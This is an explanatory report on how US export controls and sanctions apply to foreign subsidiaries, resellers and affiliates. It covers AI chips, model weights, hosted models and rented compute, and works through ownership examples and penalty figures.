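# How far US controls on access to AI reach through the subsidiaries of multinational companies

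## What does it mean for a US rule to reach a foreign subsidiary?

Export controls and economic sanctions are the main legal tools the United States uses to limit what foreign governments, companies and individuals can get from American business. Export controls cover particular items, such as a type of chip or a piece of source code. A company needs a license, meaning the government's permission for that transaction, before it sends a controlled item to certain countries or customers. Sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, companies and countries, more or less whatever the goods are. Both are extraterritorial, meaning they apply outside American territory. Most of the hard cases involve multinationals, because a multinational is usually dozens of legally separate companies, each with the nationality of the country where it is incorporated.

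### The two agencies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The part of those rules titled *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines which items are "subject to the EAR". These include anything in the United States, anything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods, because of the American parts or technology used to make them. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

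The EAR also cover more than shipments across borders. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, so a Singapore firm that hands a controlled server to another Singapore firm may need a license although nothing crosses a border. A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, even if nothing is shipped. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Similarly, if an American company's Dublin office shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer, that is a reexport to China, with some exceptions.

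The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs sanctions programs, most of which rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes several types. Some cut off nearly all trade with a place, such as Cuba or North Korea, and some restrict one sector of a country's economy. Others name individuals and companies, which OFAC puts on its Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. Americans must freeze any property of a listed party that comes into their possession, and generally may not deal with that party. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, if blocked parties together own half or more of a company, directly or indirectly, that company is also blocked, even if it is not listed.

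BIS's Entity List names foreign parties that cannot receive specified items without a license. It restricts less than OFAC's list does, because an American firm can usually still buy from an Entity List company or pay it.

OFAC can impose civil penalties on a strict-liability basis, so a company may owe one even if it had no reason to know the transaction was illegal. Willful violations of either body of law are crimes, which the Justice Department prosecutes, and carry up to 20 years in prison.

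### Subsidiaries, branches, resellers and parents

A subsidiary is a separate legal entity that another company owns or controls, so it signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. A branch is the same company working from another address. Orrick's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a law firm's guide for foreign businesses setting up in the United Kingdom, says the practical reason for choosing a subsidiary is that it helps to ring-fence the parent's liabilities, which a branch cannot do. Irish law likewise treats a branch as one legal entity with its parent, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

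American sanctions apply differently to foreign branches and foreign subsidiaries. OFAC's rules bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the United States, and every company incorporated there, including its foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. If a Delaware company sells through a Dublin branch, the Delaware company is the seller and every sanctions program applies to the sale. If it sells through an Irish subsidiary, the seller is an Irish company, and only some programs bind it directly. The Cuba and Iran programs do, and the North Korea program does if a US financial institution owns or controls the subsidiary. Under the Iran rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, an American company owns or controls a foreign one if it holds at least half the equity by vote or value, holds a majority of the board seats, or otherwise controls the company's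 actions, policies or personnel decisions.

Under the remaining programs, OFAC can still penalize the Irish subsidiary, like any other foreign company, if it causes an American company to break sanctions. The subsidiary can easily do that by filling orders with the help of its parent's staff or servers, or by taking payment through a New York bank.

Under US corporate law, a parent company is generally not liable for what its subsidiaries do. The Supreme Court called this a bedrock principle in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a dispute over a parent's liability for pollution at a subsidiary's plant. The exceptions are narrow. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cross-border guide to parent company liability for foreign subsidiaries* (2021), the plaintiff has to show that the subsidiary was the parent's agent or its alter ego, with no real independence from it. But the principle only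 covers a parent's liability for its subsidiary's acts. It does not stop Congress from placing a duty on the subsidiary itself, and it does not protect a parent whose own employees took part in a prohibited sale.

Most export controls attach duties to an item, so it matters little whether the foreign company holding the item is a subsidiary. The Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice summarize this in their *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024) as "the law follows the goods." In their example, an American exporter ships an item to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates and asks the distributor to send it on to Iran. That is a reexport to Iran, and both companies could be liable. The distributor is a reseller, which buys from a supplier and sells on under its own contracts, usually with no shares linking the two. The sanctions rules apply less readily to a reseller than to a subsidiary,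 but under the EAR a reseller that holds a controlled item is in much the same position as anyone else who holds one.

The ultimate parent is the company at the top of an ownership chain, however many holding companies lie in between. Affiliates are companies in the same group. The OECD's *Glossary* of foreign-investment terms counts enterprises as affiliated when one has a direct investment in the other, even through intermediaries, or when both have the same direct investor.

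### Whose subsidiary?

The phrase "using a foreign subsidiary to get round US controls" can refer to either of two problems that have little in common beyond the word "subsidiary".

One question is whether American law binds the seller or the sale when a US company's foreign subsidiary sells to a restricted customer. The standard case is the disk-drive maker Seagate. In April 2023 BIS announced a $300 million penalty against Seagate's California and Singapore companies together, to resolve allegations that they had shipped millions of drives to the Chinese firm Huawei without a license.

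The other problem concerns the buyer. When a restricted company's foreign subsidiary, say the Singapore arm of a Chinese firm, buys from a US company, the question is whether the parent's restriction also covers the subsidiary. The rules differ by agency and product. OFAC applies its 50 percent rule. BIS wrote a similar test for the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025 but then suspended it, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. For advanced AI chips, BIS requires a license for any buyer outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

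Exporters had some reason to doubt that this last requirement was still in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the doubt to May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that had incorporated the older headquarters test. BIS confirmed in guidance of May 31, 2026 that the test still applied. A follow-up two weeks later, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), added that the guidance covers the chips as well as computers and other products containing them.

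The two problems require different things of the people who must comply. An American company knows who its own subsidiaries are, and if one of them breaks the rules, the parent in the United States has assets to lose. A buyer's owners are strangers to the seller and may have nothing in the United States that a court could seize, so the seller has to find out who they are.

### Weights, hosted models and rented compute

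Huawei has to receive a disk drive before it can use it, but a customer can get most of the benefit of AI remotely, without receiving the chips or the model. It therefore matters exactly what a rule is meant to control.

Model weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Sending the file abroad looks like an ordinary export. In January 2025, BIS created a control classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It never enforced that rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the classification among the provisions that BIS removed in November 2026. Unpublished American weights would then appear to fall into EAR99, the residual category for items not on the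 control list, which generally need a license only for embargoed destinations, restricted parties or prohibited uses. Published software and information are outside the EAR, so weights that a developer posts for anyone to download should be too.

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers. The customer sends requests and receives answers but never holds the model's weights. The provider can see which account sent a request and can close that account the same day. Whether giving a customer this kind of access counts as an export is an open legal question, but the Commerce Department acted as if its powers extended that far in June 2026, when it ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licenses before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic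 ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

A company that has its own model, or has downloaded someone else's, may lack only compute, the processing capacity to train or run it. It can rent this from abroad, for example by logging in from Shanghai to chips in a Malaysian data center. The provider can cut the customer off but often knows little about what the customer is running. BIS regulates these rentals through the hardware. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will give a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. If the data center takes on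 such customers later, its owner or operator must get the license. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was meant to close a way around existing chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

### A worked example

Suppose an American company develops a model and hosts it on its own servers. It sells abroad through an Irish subsidiary, which supplies a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller sells a Singapore customer access to the model. Company A, which is Chinese, owns part of the customer directly and part through a holding company.

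| Party | Place | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | United States | Runs the model; owns the Irish subsidiary |
| Irish subsidiary | Ireland | Separate company; sells to the reseller |
| Reseller | Singapore | Outside the developer's group; sells to the customer |
| Customer | Singapore | A holds 30 percent, the holding company 25 percent, other investors 45 percent |
| Holding company | Not specified | A owns 60 percent of it |
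| Company A | China | May or may not be on a US list |

The customer has a contract with a Singapore reseller, which has a contract with the developer's Irish subsidiary. Does US law bind either company, and does it matter whether the servers are in Virginia or Dublin? If the customer turns out to be off limits, it is not obvious which company has broken a rule, because the reseller dealt with the customer directly, the Irish subsidiary may never have heard its name, and the developer's machines did the work. Irish or Singapore law might also forbid what US law requires, and obeying a foreign law does not excuse a breach of the EAR.

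It also matters whether the customer counts as A's company under a given rule. A's own stake is only 30 percent, so A reaches half only if the rule counts enough of the holding company's 25 percent, which it could count in full, in proportion or not at all. A headquarters test is hard to apply, because it is unclear who the ultimate parent is when no shareholder has a majority, and A might run the customer day to day anyway. A's own status matters too. OFAC may have blocked it, BIS may have put it on the Entity List, or it may be a Chinese company that no agency has named.

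The customer might instead ask for a copy of the weights to run in its own building, or only for time on advanced chips in a Singapore data center. Since November 19, sending such chips to Singapore has required a license unless they are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports. So for a customer buying chip time, who owns the data center matters as well as who owns the customer.

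Somebody also has to find out the facts in the table, and nobody in the chain of sale knows them at the start. The reseller has the customer's paperwork and the developer has the usage logs. Which of them has to find out who owns the customer, how far up the chain of ownership do they have to look, and what should they do if they cannot tell?

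## On what legal grounds does the US bind companies abroad?

Congress gave the Commerce Department and the Treasury different powers. Under ECRA, the President controls exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. The statute also covers Americans' activities anywhere in the world, but only in a few fields, such as nuclear explosives, missiles and foreign military intelligence. IEEPA, which the President can use after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, covers people and property subject to US jurisdiction. In practice, Commerce reaches foreign companies mainly through goods, software and technology, and the Treasury mainly through the Americans they deal with. An Irish subsidiary's sale may therefore fall under one agency's rules but not the other's.

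### US origin

An item of US origin stays subject to the EAR however often it changes hands. The EAR also cover goods passing through the United States from one foreign country to another. Software and technology count as items too, and technology means information for developing, producing or using a product. An office chair made in Ohio, for example, is still subject to the EAR in Nairobi, but almost anyone there can buy it without a license.

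A rule based on origin covers every subsidiary that handles an American item, because the duty follows the item. It does not cover goods that a foreign company makes itself, which may contain few American parts or none. BIS has two further rules for deciding when those goods are subject to the EAR.

### The de minimis rule

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product containing American parts is subject to the EAR only if its controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. The share is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

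American parts count toward a product's American share only if they would themselves need a license, or in most cases a license exception, to go to the product's final destination, according to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*. A product's American share can therefore vary by destination. To calculate it, the manufacturer classifies each American part, adds up the fair market value of those that count and divides by the value of the finished product. This calculation is unnecessary if the product would not need a license for that destination anyway, according to BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* (2025).

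Suppose a German company makes an industrial scanner that normally sells for $100,000. It contains a $20,000 American sensor, which needs a license for China but not for Japan, and $10,000 of ordinary American parts, which need a license for North Korea but not for China or Japan.

| Sale | American parts that count | Share | Limit | Subject to the EAR under this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, at $100,000 | None | 0% | 25% | No |
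| China, at $100,000 | Sensor ($20,000) | 20% | 25% | No |
| China, at $75,000 | Sensor ($20,000) | 26.7% | 25% | Yes |
| North Korea, at $100,000 | Sensor and other parts ($30,000) | 30% | 10% | Yes |

The second Chinese sale is subject to the EAR only because the German company gave a discount. The company would then have to check whether the scanner itself, as BIS classifies it, needs a license for China. Valuation mistakes can be expensive. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalties Issued for Export Violations* describes a $1 million settlement with a company that used faulty valuation methods and wrongly concluded that its foreign-made goods were under the 25 percent threshold.

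Some foreign-made items are subject to the EAR if they contain any amount of the relevant American content. If the sensor in the scanner were a "600 series" item, a category of military goods on the Commerce Department's list, the sale to China would be subject to the EAR even if the sensor cost five dollars. The same goes for foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled American encryption technology, and for certain chipmaking machines bound for China that contain a controlled American chip. For one class of lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, the usual allowance for American content applies if the country that first exports the machine also controls it. BIS notes in part 734 of the EAR that Japan added such equipment to its control list in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

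### The foreign direct product rule

A foreign-made product with no American parts can also be subject to the EAR because of how it was made. The foreign direct product rule applies if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the direct product of such technology. Essential equipment includes testing machines. The item must also meet a second condition, usually about where it is going or who will get it.

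The foreign direct product rule is a family of rules that BIS has added to over the years. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists them in a single table by the technology used, the resulting product, and the destination or customer that triggers control. The general national security rule covers only destinations in certain country groups. Others apply to Russia and Belarus, to Iran, or to supercomputers in China. Under the rule BIS wrote for Huawei in 2020, a foreign chip made with specified American software or tools is subject to the EAR if the maker knows that Huawei is a party to the transaction, or that the chip will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders.

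For AI the most important version is the one on advanced computing. Take an AI chip that a factory in Taiwan makes to an American company's design:

1. The chip has to be of a listed type, which the most powerful AI chips are.
2. The factory has to depend on listed American technology, directly or through its equipment. American tools are so common in advanced chip factories that this is rarely in doubt.
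3. The chip has to be going somewhere, and any location in the world will do.

The chip is therefore subject to the EAR from the start, and so are many foreign-made servers that contain such chips. A Malaysian data center that bought such servers from a Taiwanese assembler holds items subject to US law, even if it has never dealt with an American.

Most of these rules apply only if the company has "knowledge" of the destination or customer. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A company can ask its supplier to certify which products are covered, but BIS does not consider the certificate enough diligence by itself. BIS can also notify a single company that a particular foreign-made item is subject to the EAR under these rules and needs a license. The notice can be oral if a written one follows within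 two working days.

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS tried to extend the foreign direct product rule to AI models by treating a data center full of controlled chips as the plant and the weights of an advanced model trained there as the product. A model trained in Paris on American chips would have been subject to the EAR anywhere in the world, and so would modified copies of it. The text was still in the regulations in August 2026, but it covered only weights under classification 4E091, which BIS removed in November, so it no longer applies to anything.

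### US persons

Most sanctions apply to US persons, a term that includes an American company's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. The definition in the eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* covers a French tourist in Chicago, the New York office of a Japanese bank, and an American engineer who works for an Irish subsidiary in Dublin. Under most programs, the engineer's employer may legally make a sale that she is barred from helping with, so companies often tell American staff to stay out of such business.

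The Iran sanctions regulations restrict US persons more broadly than export controls do. They forbid a US person to supply goods, technology or services to Iran, directly or indirectly, and forbid anyone to supply them to Iran from the United States. The ban on services is not limited to a list, so it covers a consultant's advice or an hour of computing. The regulations also forbid supplying a customer in a third country if the supplier knows or has reason to know that the goods or services are intended specifically for Iran.

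The EAR also have much narrower rules about people. These restrict US persons' activities related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and certain military-intelligence customers, even when no item involved is subject to the EAR.

When sanctions don't cover foreign subsidiaries, a multinational can keep doing business with a sanctioned country by moving that business to one of them. Congress and the Treasury have fully closed this gap for only two countries.

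### The Cuba and Iran exceptions

The Cuba regulations rest on an older statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (TWEA). They apply to any "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", a term they use instead of "US person". Under 31 CFR 515.329, that includes any corporation or other organization that Americans own or control, wherever it is organized or does business. So a Canadian subsidiary of an Ohio company is in much the same position as its parent. For years the Treasury licensed some subsidiaries' trade with Cuba, until Congress largely ended the practice in the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992.

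The Iran rule is more recent. TURBOFAC's *OFAC IRAN IFSR 31 CFR 561.202*, an entry in a commercial database of sanctions law, explains that until 2012 the basic Iran prohibitions covered Americans and their foreign branches but generally not their foreign subsidiaries. A narrower rule did bar foreign subsidiaries of American financial institutions from knowingly dealing with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012 then required the Treasury to extend the basic prohibitions to foreign companies that Americans own or control. OFAC did so that December in section 560.215 of its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012).

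Without making the subsidiary a US person, section 560.215 bars it from knowingly engaging in a transaction with the government of Iran, or with anyone under that government's jurisdiction, if the transaction would be illegal for a US person. "Knowingly" includes having reason to know. People under Iran's jurisdiction include anyone ordinarily resident there and any company such a person owns or controls. If the Irish subsidiary sells to a trading firm in Dubai and has reason to know that the owner lives in Tehran, it has broken the rule, even if the product has no American content and the payment is in euros.

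A note to section 560.215 makes a US person, such as an American parent company, liable for the civil penalty if any foreign entity it owns or controls violates the prohibition. This departs from the usual principle that a parent is not liable for what its subsidiaries do. The government does not have to show that the parent took part in the sale or knew about it. Most of the parent's permissions also cover the subsidiary, so the subsidiary can generally sell food or medicine to Iran on the same terms.

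According to TURBOFAC's *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, the Iran program is the only IEEPA program that applies most of its prohibitions to all foreign companies that Americans own or control. An American group's foreign subsidiary can therefore legally do business with a Russian customer, if that customer is not blocked and no Americans or American items are involved, but not with an Iranian one.

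The Treasury can suspend and reinstate a rule like this without new legislation. In January 2016, when the nuclear agreement with Iran took effect, OFAC issued General License H, which let US-owned foreign companies do most kinds of business with Iran. They still could not ship goods from the United States or send payments through American banks. After President Trump announced the US withdrawal from the agreement on May 8, 2018, OFAC revoked the license on June 27 and gave the subsidiaries until November 4 to wind down their Iranian business. A European subsidiary that had signed a five-year Iranian contract in early 2016 had to abandon it about halfway through.

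### Facilitation and causing

Several sanctions programs forbid US persons to facilitate certain foreign transactions, so American staff may be unable to help a foreign subsidiary even where the program does not bind the subsidiary itself. Under the Iran program, a US person, including a US headquarters, may not approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreign person's transaction that would be illegal for a US person. Section 560.417 also bars headquarters from referring an Iranian inquiry to a foreign affiliate, or from changing the group's approval procedures so that the affiliate can proceed without headquarters.

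This is a serious constraint on multinationals because their parents and subsidiaries share so much work. General License H had to deal with it separately. It let American parents change their policies so that subsidiaries could trade with Iran. It also let them keep providing those subsidiaries with automated, globally integrated computer systems such as email and accounting. Without the second permission, an Irish subsidiary that booked an Iranian order in a database hosted in Virginia could have put its parent in breach.

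Facilitation rules apply to Americans who help with a transaction they could not legally carry out themselves, while 50 USC 1705 lets OFAC penalize a foreign company for causing an American violation. The statute makes it unlawful for any person to violate a sanctions rule, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause a violation. Congress added "cause" in 2007. The ban on causing a violation applies only if there is a violation with an American connection and the foreign company caused it, though the American involved may be innocent.

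Suppose the Singapore reseller tells the American developer that a customer in Tehran is in Singapore, and the developer's servers in the United States answer the customer's requests. The developer has unknowingly violated American law by supplying a service to Iran, and the reseller has caused that violation, although it has no American owners, staff or products. If the reseller had sold access to a Korean model on Korean servers and taken payment in won, it would not have caused an American violation.

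OFAC's Iran rules also bind foreigners on the ground that goods, technology or services were exported from the United States. A foreigner may not reexport them from a third country to Iran if they are of a kind that needed a license and the foreigner knows, or has reason to know, that they are meant for Iran. The ban does not apply if a foreign manufacturer has substantially transformed them or if they make up less than 10 percent of the value of a foreign product, though the EAR may still require a license.

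### Secondary sanctions

The United States can use secondary sanctions to put pressure on a foreign company, even one with no American owners, parts, staff or bank. It threatens to stop Americans from dealing with the company if the company keeps doing business with a sanctioned party, but does not claim that the company has broken American law.

Under the Iran regulations, for example, the Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the Secretary of State, can block the property of any person who has materially assisted the National Iranian Oil Company or Iran's central bank on or after November 5, 2018, the day after the wind-down period for subsidiaries ended. A Greek shipping firm that carries the oil company's crude commits no offense under US law if there is no American connection. But the Treasury can add the firm to the blocked persons list, and then American banks must freeze its money,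 insurers must drop it and most international banks will probably close its accounts. The usual threat to foreign banks is the loss of their accounts at American banks, through which they clear dollar payments. An executive order of December 2023 put foreign banks at that risk for handling transactions that involve Russia's military industry.

Similarly, BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, without first proving any violation.

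The US can reach a company wherever it is incorporated and whoever owns it, but there are practical limits. Each designation requires a decision by officials in Washington and often causes diplomatic friction, and the threat means little to a firm that does not need dollars or American suppliers. A small refinery in China that buys Iranian oil in yuan, for example, may have almost nothing to lose.

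### Proof and penalties

OFAC can impose civil penalties regardless of intent (strict liability). ECRA's civil penalty clause does not mention intent either, but its criminal clause applies only to a person who "willfully" commits, attempts to commit or conspires to commit a violation (Justia, *2019 US Code*, 2019). "Willfully" means, roughly, knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

But strict liability has limits, because many of the rules that matter most to companies abroad include a knowledge requirement. The Iran subsidiary rule requires actual knowledge or reason to know, as does the ban on reexports to Iran by foreigners. Most foreign direct product rules require knowledge of the destination or customer. If an Irish company sends an American chip straight to China without a license, BIS need not prove what the company knew, but if the rule depends on the buyer's plans, BIS has to show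 that the company knew of them or avoided finding out.

The maximum civil penalties, per violation, are:

| Statute | Main use | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Most sanctions, including Iran | $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| TWEA | Cuba | $111,308 |
| ECRA | Export controls | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

The two sanctions figures come from OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) and the ECRA figure from BIS's *Penalties* page. They date from January 2025 but still apply. Agencies normally raise them each year, but the White House budget office canceled the 2026 adjustment because the government shutdown of late 2025 had prevented publication of the October price data that the formula needs, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties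 Nixed for 2026* (2026). Each criminal violation of ECRA can bring a fine of up to $1 million and a prison sentence. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which may be worse than a fine for a firm that depends on American items.

For expensive goods, the maximum penalty depends on the value of the transaction. Twice that value exceeds the flat ECRA amount once a sale is above about $187,000, so an unlicensed $10 million order of AI chips carries a maximum penalty of $20 million. For cheap services, the flat amount applies, because twice the value of a $20 subscription is only $40. If OFAC treated 100 such subscriptions as 100 violations, the maximum would be $37.77 million on $2,000 of sales. OFAC rarely imposes penalties near the maximum. Under its enforcement guidelines, if a company reports a violation itself and the case is not egregious, the starting point is half the transaction's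 value, up to $188,850.

Officials at BIS think their maximum penalty is too low. In a February statement (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), the head of BIS enforcement contrasted it with the roughly $1.2 million per violation available for illegal exports of military items. A bill in the U.S. Congress would raise the ECRA maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44–0 in April 2026, according to CongressDocket's bill-tracking page *H.R. 5853* (2025), and Senators Kennedy and Kim have sponsored a matching bill, the U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*. The higher flat amount would matter most for cheap online services, and the limit of four times the value would matter most for chips.

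### Services that ship nothing

Sanctions rules apply fairly easily to a hosted model because they explicitly cover services. They exempt "information or informational materials" such as films and publications, but under the Iran regulations the exemption doesn't cover material that is not fully created and in existence at the date of the transaction. An answer that a model writes on request would therefore seem not to qualify.

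The EAR apply less easily to AI access because they mostly regulate items, but they do cover some things close to pure access. A software key that lets a user run a program needs the same authorization as the program itself. Sending someone a password needs authorization if the sender knows it will release controlled software or technology that the recipient is not allowed to have. Someone could argue that an account key for a model is a software key, though the customer never receives a copy of the program. With rented computing, the chips in the data center are items even if the service is not.

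| Ground | Trigger | Could it attach to a service that ships nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| US origin | An American item moves, or someone releases controlled technology or source code | Uncertain. An answer might contain controlled technology, but merely using a model does not release its weights |
| De minimis | A foreign-made item contains enough controlled American content | No, unless the customer receives software or technology |
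| Foreign direct product | American technology or equipment helped to make a foreign item | Not to the service itself, but it covers the chips that the service runs on |
| US person, sanctions | An American, or anyone in the United States, supplies a sanctioned party or country | Yes |
| US person, EAR | An American supports a listed weapons or military-intelligence activity | Yes, but only for those activities |
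| Cuba and Iran subsidiary rules | A foreign company that Americans own or control deals with either country | Yes |
| Facilitation | An American helps with a foreign company's sale that would be illegal for an American | Yes, in programs that forbid it |
| Causing | A foreign company brings about someone else's violation | Yes, if the sale involves American servers, staff or banks |
| Secondary sanctions | A foreign company does business that the US government has said it will punish | Yes, with no American connection needed |

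## How is a company judged to belong to a restricted group?

A ban on selling to a Chinese company does little if its Singapore subsidiary can place the same order, so any restriction on a customer needs a test for which other companies it covers. American agencies use four tests. A restriction can cover only the companies that an agency names, or it can extend to any company at least half owned by restricted parties, any company they control, or any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a particular country.

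### Listing by name

BIS currently applies the Entity List by name. A committee of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote. A listing covers the named company and its branches in the same country. It does not cover subsidiaries, which are legally distinct, unless BIS lists them too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. The restriction did not apply to that office unless BIS had listed it separately or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company.

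The risk-data firm Kharon found a typical case in Shanghai Suochen, a Chinese engineering-software company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2025 for supplying the country's military industry. Several of its second-tier subsidiaries had for years done business with military customers, including the People's Liberation Army, but were not on the list. A few other subsidiaries were based in the West.

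Sellers can easily comply with a list of names by screening customers against it automatically, but the government has to decide on each name. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that as of June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

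Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department, the Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list it "for months", according to International Business Times' *Bessent Calls Out Commerce Over Megaspeed Scandal as Nvidia Faces Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). The Commerce Department, which controls the process, listed it on November 23. Commerce also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Listing Apex does not restrict Alibaba, because restrictions don't pass from a subsidiary up to its parent.

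### The 50 percent rule

OFAC judges a company by the share of it that blocked parties own. In February 2008 it announced that it would treat a company as blocked if a blocked party owned at least half of it. According to the law firm White & Case, OFAC did not then add together the stakes of different blocked parties, so two sanctioned businessmen with 40 percent each could own most of a company without it being blocked. OFAC has added such stakes together since August 2014, when it published *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests* (2014).

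OFAC also counts a stake held through another company, but only if blocked parties own at least half of that company. It then counts the whole stake.

Suppose OFAC has blocked Company A, which owns 30 percent of the Singapore customer from the earlier example. Company A also owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns another 25 percent of the customer.

1. A owns more than half of the holding company, so the holding company is blocked.
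2. Both shareholders are now blocked, so both of their stakes count in full: 30 + 25 = 55 percent.
3. The total is at least 50 percent, so the customer is blocked.

Multiplying the shares would give a different answer. A's share of the holding company's stake would be 60 percent of 25 percent, or 15 percent. That would bring the total to 45 percent and leave the customer unrestricted.

If A owned only 40 percent of the holding company, and no other blocked party owned any of it, the holding company would not be blocked. Its 25 percent stake in the customer would then not count, leaving only A's own 30 percent, so the customer would not be blocked either.

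| A's stake in the holding company | Other blocked parties' stake in it | Is the holding company blocked? | OFAC's total for the customer | Total from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | Yes | 55%: blocked | 45% |
| 50% | None | Yes | 55%: blocked | 42.5% |
| 49% | None | No | 30%: not blocked | 42.25% |
| 40% | None | No | 30%: not blocked | 40% |
| 40% | 10% | Yes | 55%: blocked | 42.5% |

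OFAC's method reflects a shareholder's voting power better than its share of the profits. A shareholder with 60 percent of the holding company can normally decide how the holding company votes all of its shares in the customer, so A can direct 55 percent of the votes but is entitled to only 45 percent of the profits.

When ownership runs through a chain of companies, the results can look strange. If a blocked person owns half of one company, which owns half of a second, which owns half of a third, the third is blocked even though the person's share of its profits is only 12.5 percent. But if the same person owns 49 percent of a company that owns all of a customer, the customer is not blocked.

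### The Affiliates Rule

BIS adopted OFAC's threshold for the Entity List on September 29, 2025. It was worried that listed companies could get around the list by setting up new foreign companies to buy for them. Previously, BIS had to find each new company and publish another rule to list it.

If listed parties own at least 50 percent of a foreign company, directly or indirectly, the Affiliates Rule extends their restrictions to it. The rule counts stakes held by companies on the Entity List, companies on BIS's separate Military End-User List, and parties that OFAC has blocked under certain programs, including those on Russia, terrorism and weapons proliferation. Stakes add up across lists, so a business is restricted if an Entity List company owns 25 percent of it and a listed military end user owns another 25 percent.

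The arithmetic is otherwise the same as OFAC's, but BIS also had to decide which restrictions a subsidiary inherits, because the terms differ among Entity List companies. BIS applies the harshest of its owners' terms. In BIS's example, Company A needs a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will refuse the license. Company B needs one only for items on the control list, and BIS decides case by case. If A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent, C gets A's terms, as it would if the shares were reversed. The foreign direct product rules carry over too, so a company half owned by Huawei would fall under the special rule for Huawei.

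The rule also gives sellers a duty to find out who owns their foreign customers. Liability is strict, so a seller that unknowingly ships to a majority-owned subsidiary of a listed company has broken the rule, although BIS considers what the seller knew when setting a penalty. Under what BIS calls Red Flag 29, a seller that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out, get a license or find an exception that applies. Suppose Company A is on the Entity List, and the Singapore reseller knows about A's 30 percent stake but cannot learn who owns the holding company. The reseller would have to apply for a license to supply any item that A would need one for, even though the total listed stake might be only 30 percent.

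If a listed party is known to own less than half of a customer, that stake does not restrict the customer, but BIS treats a significant stake as a warning sign that calls for more checks. It treats shared directors the same way.

The rule has several limits:

- It covers only foreign companies, so a listed Chinese firm's subsidiary in California is outside it.
- It does not cover a listed company's unlisted parent, or the parent's other subsidiaries.
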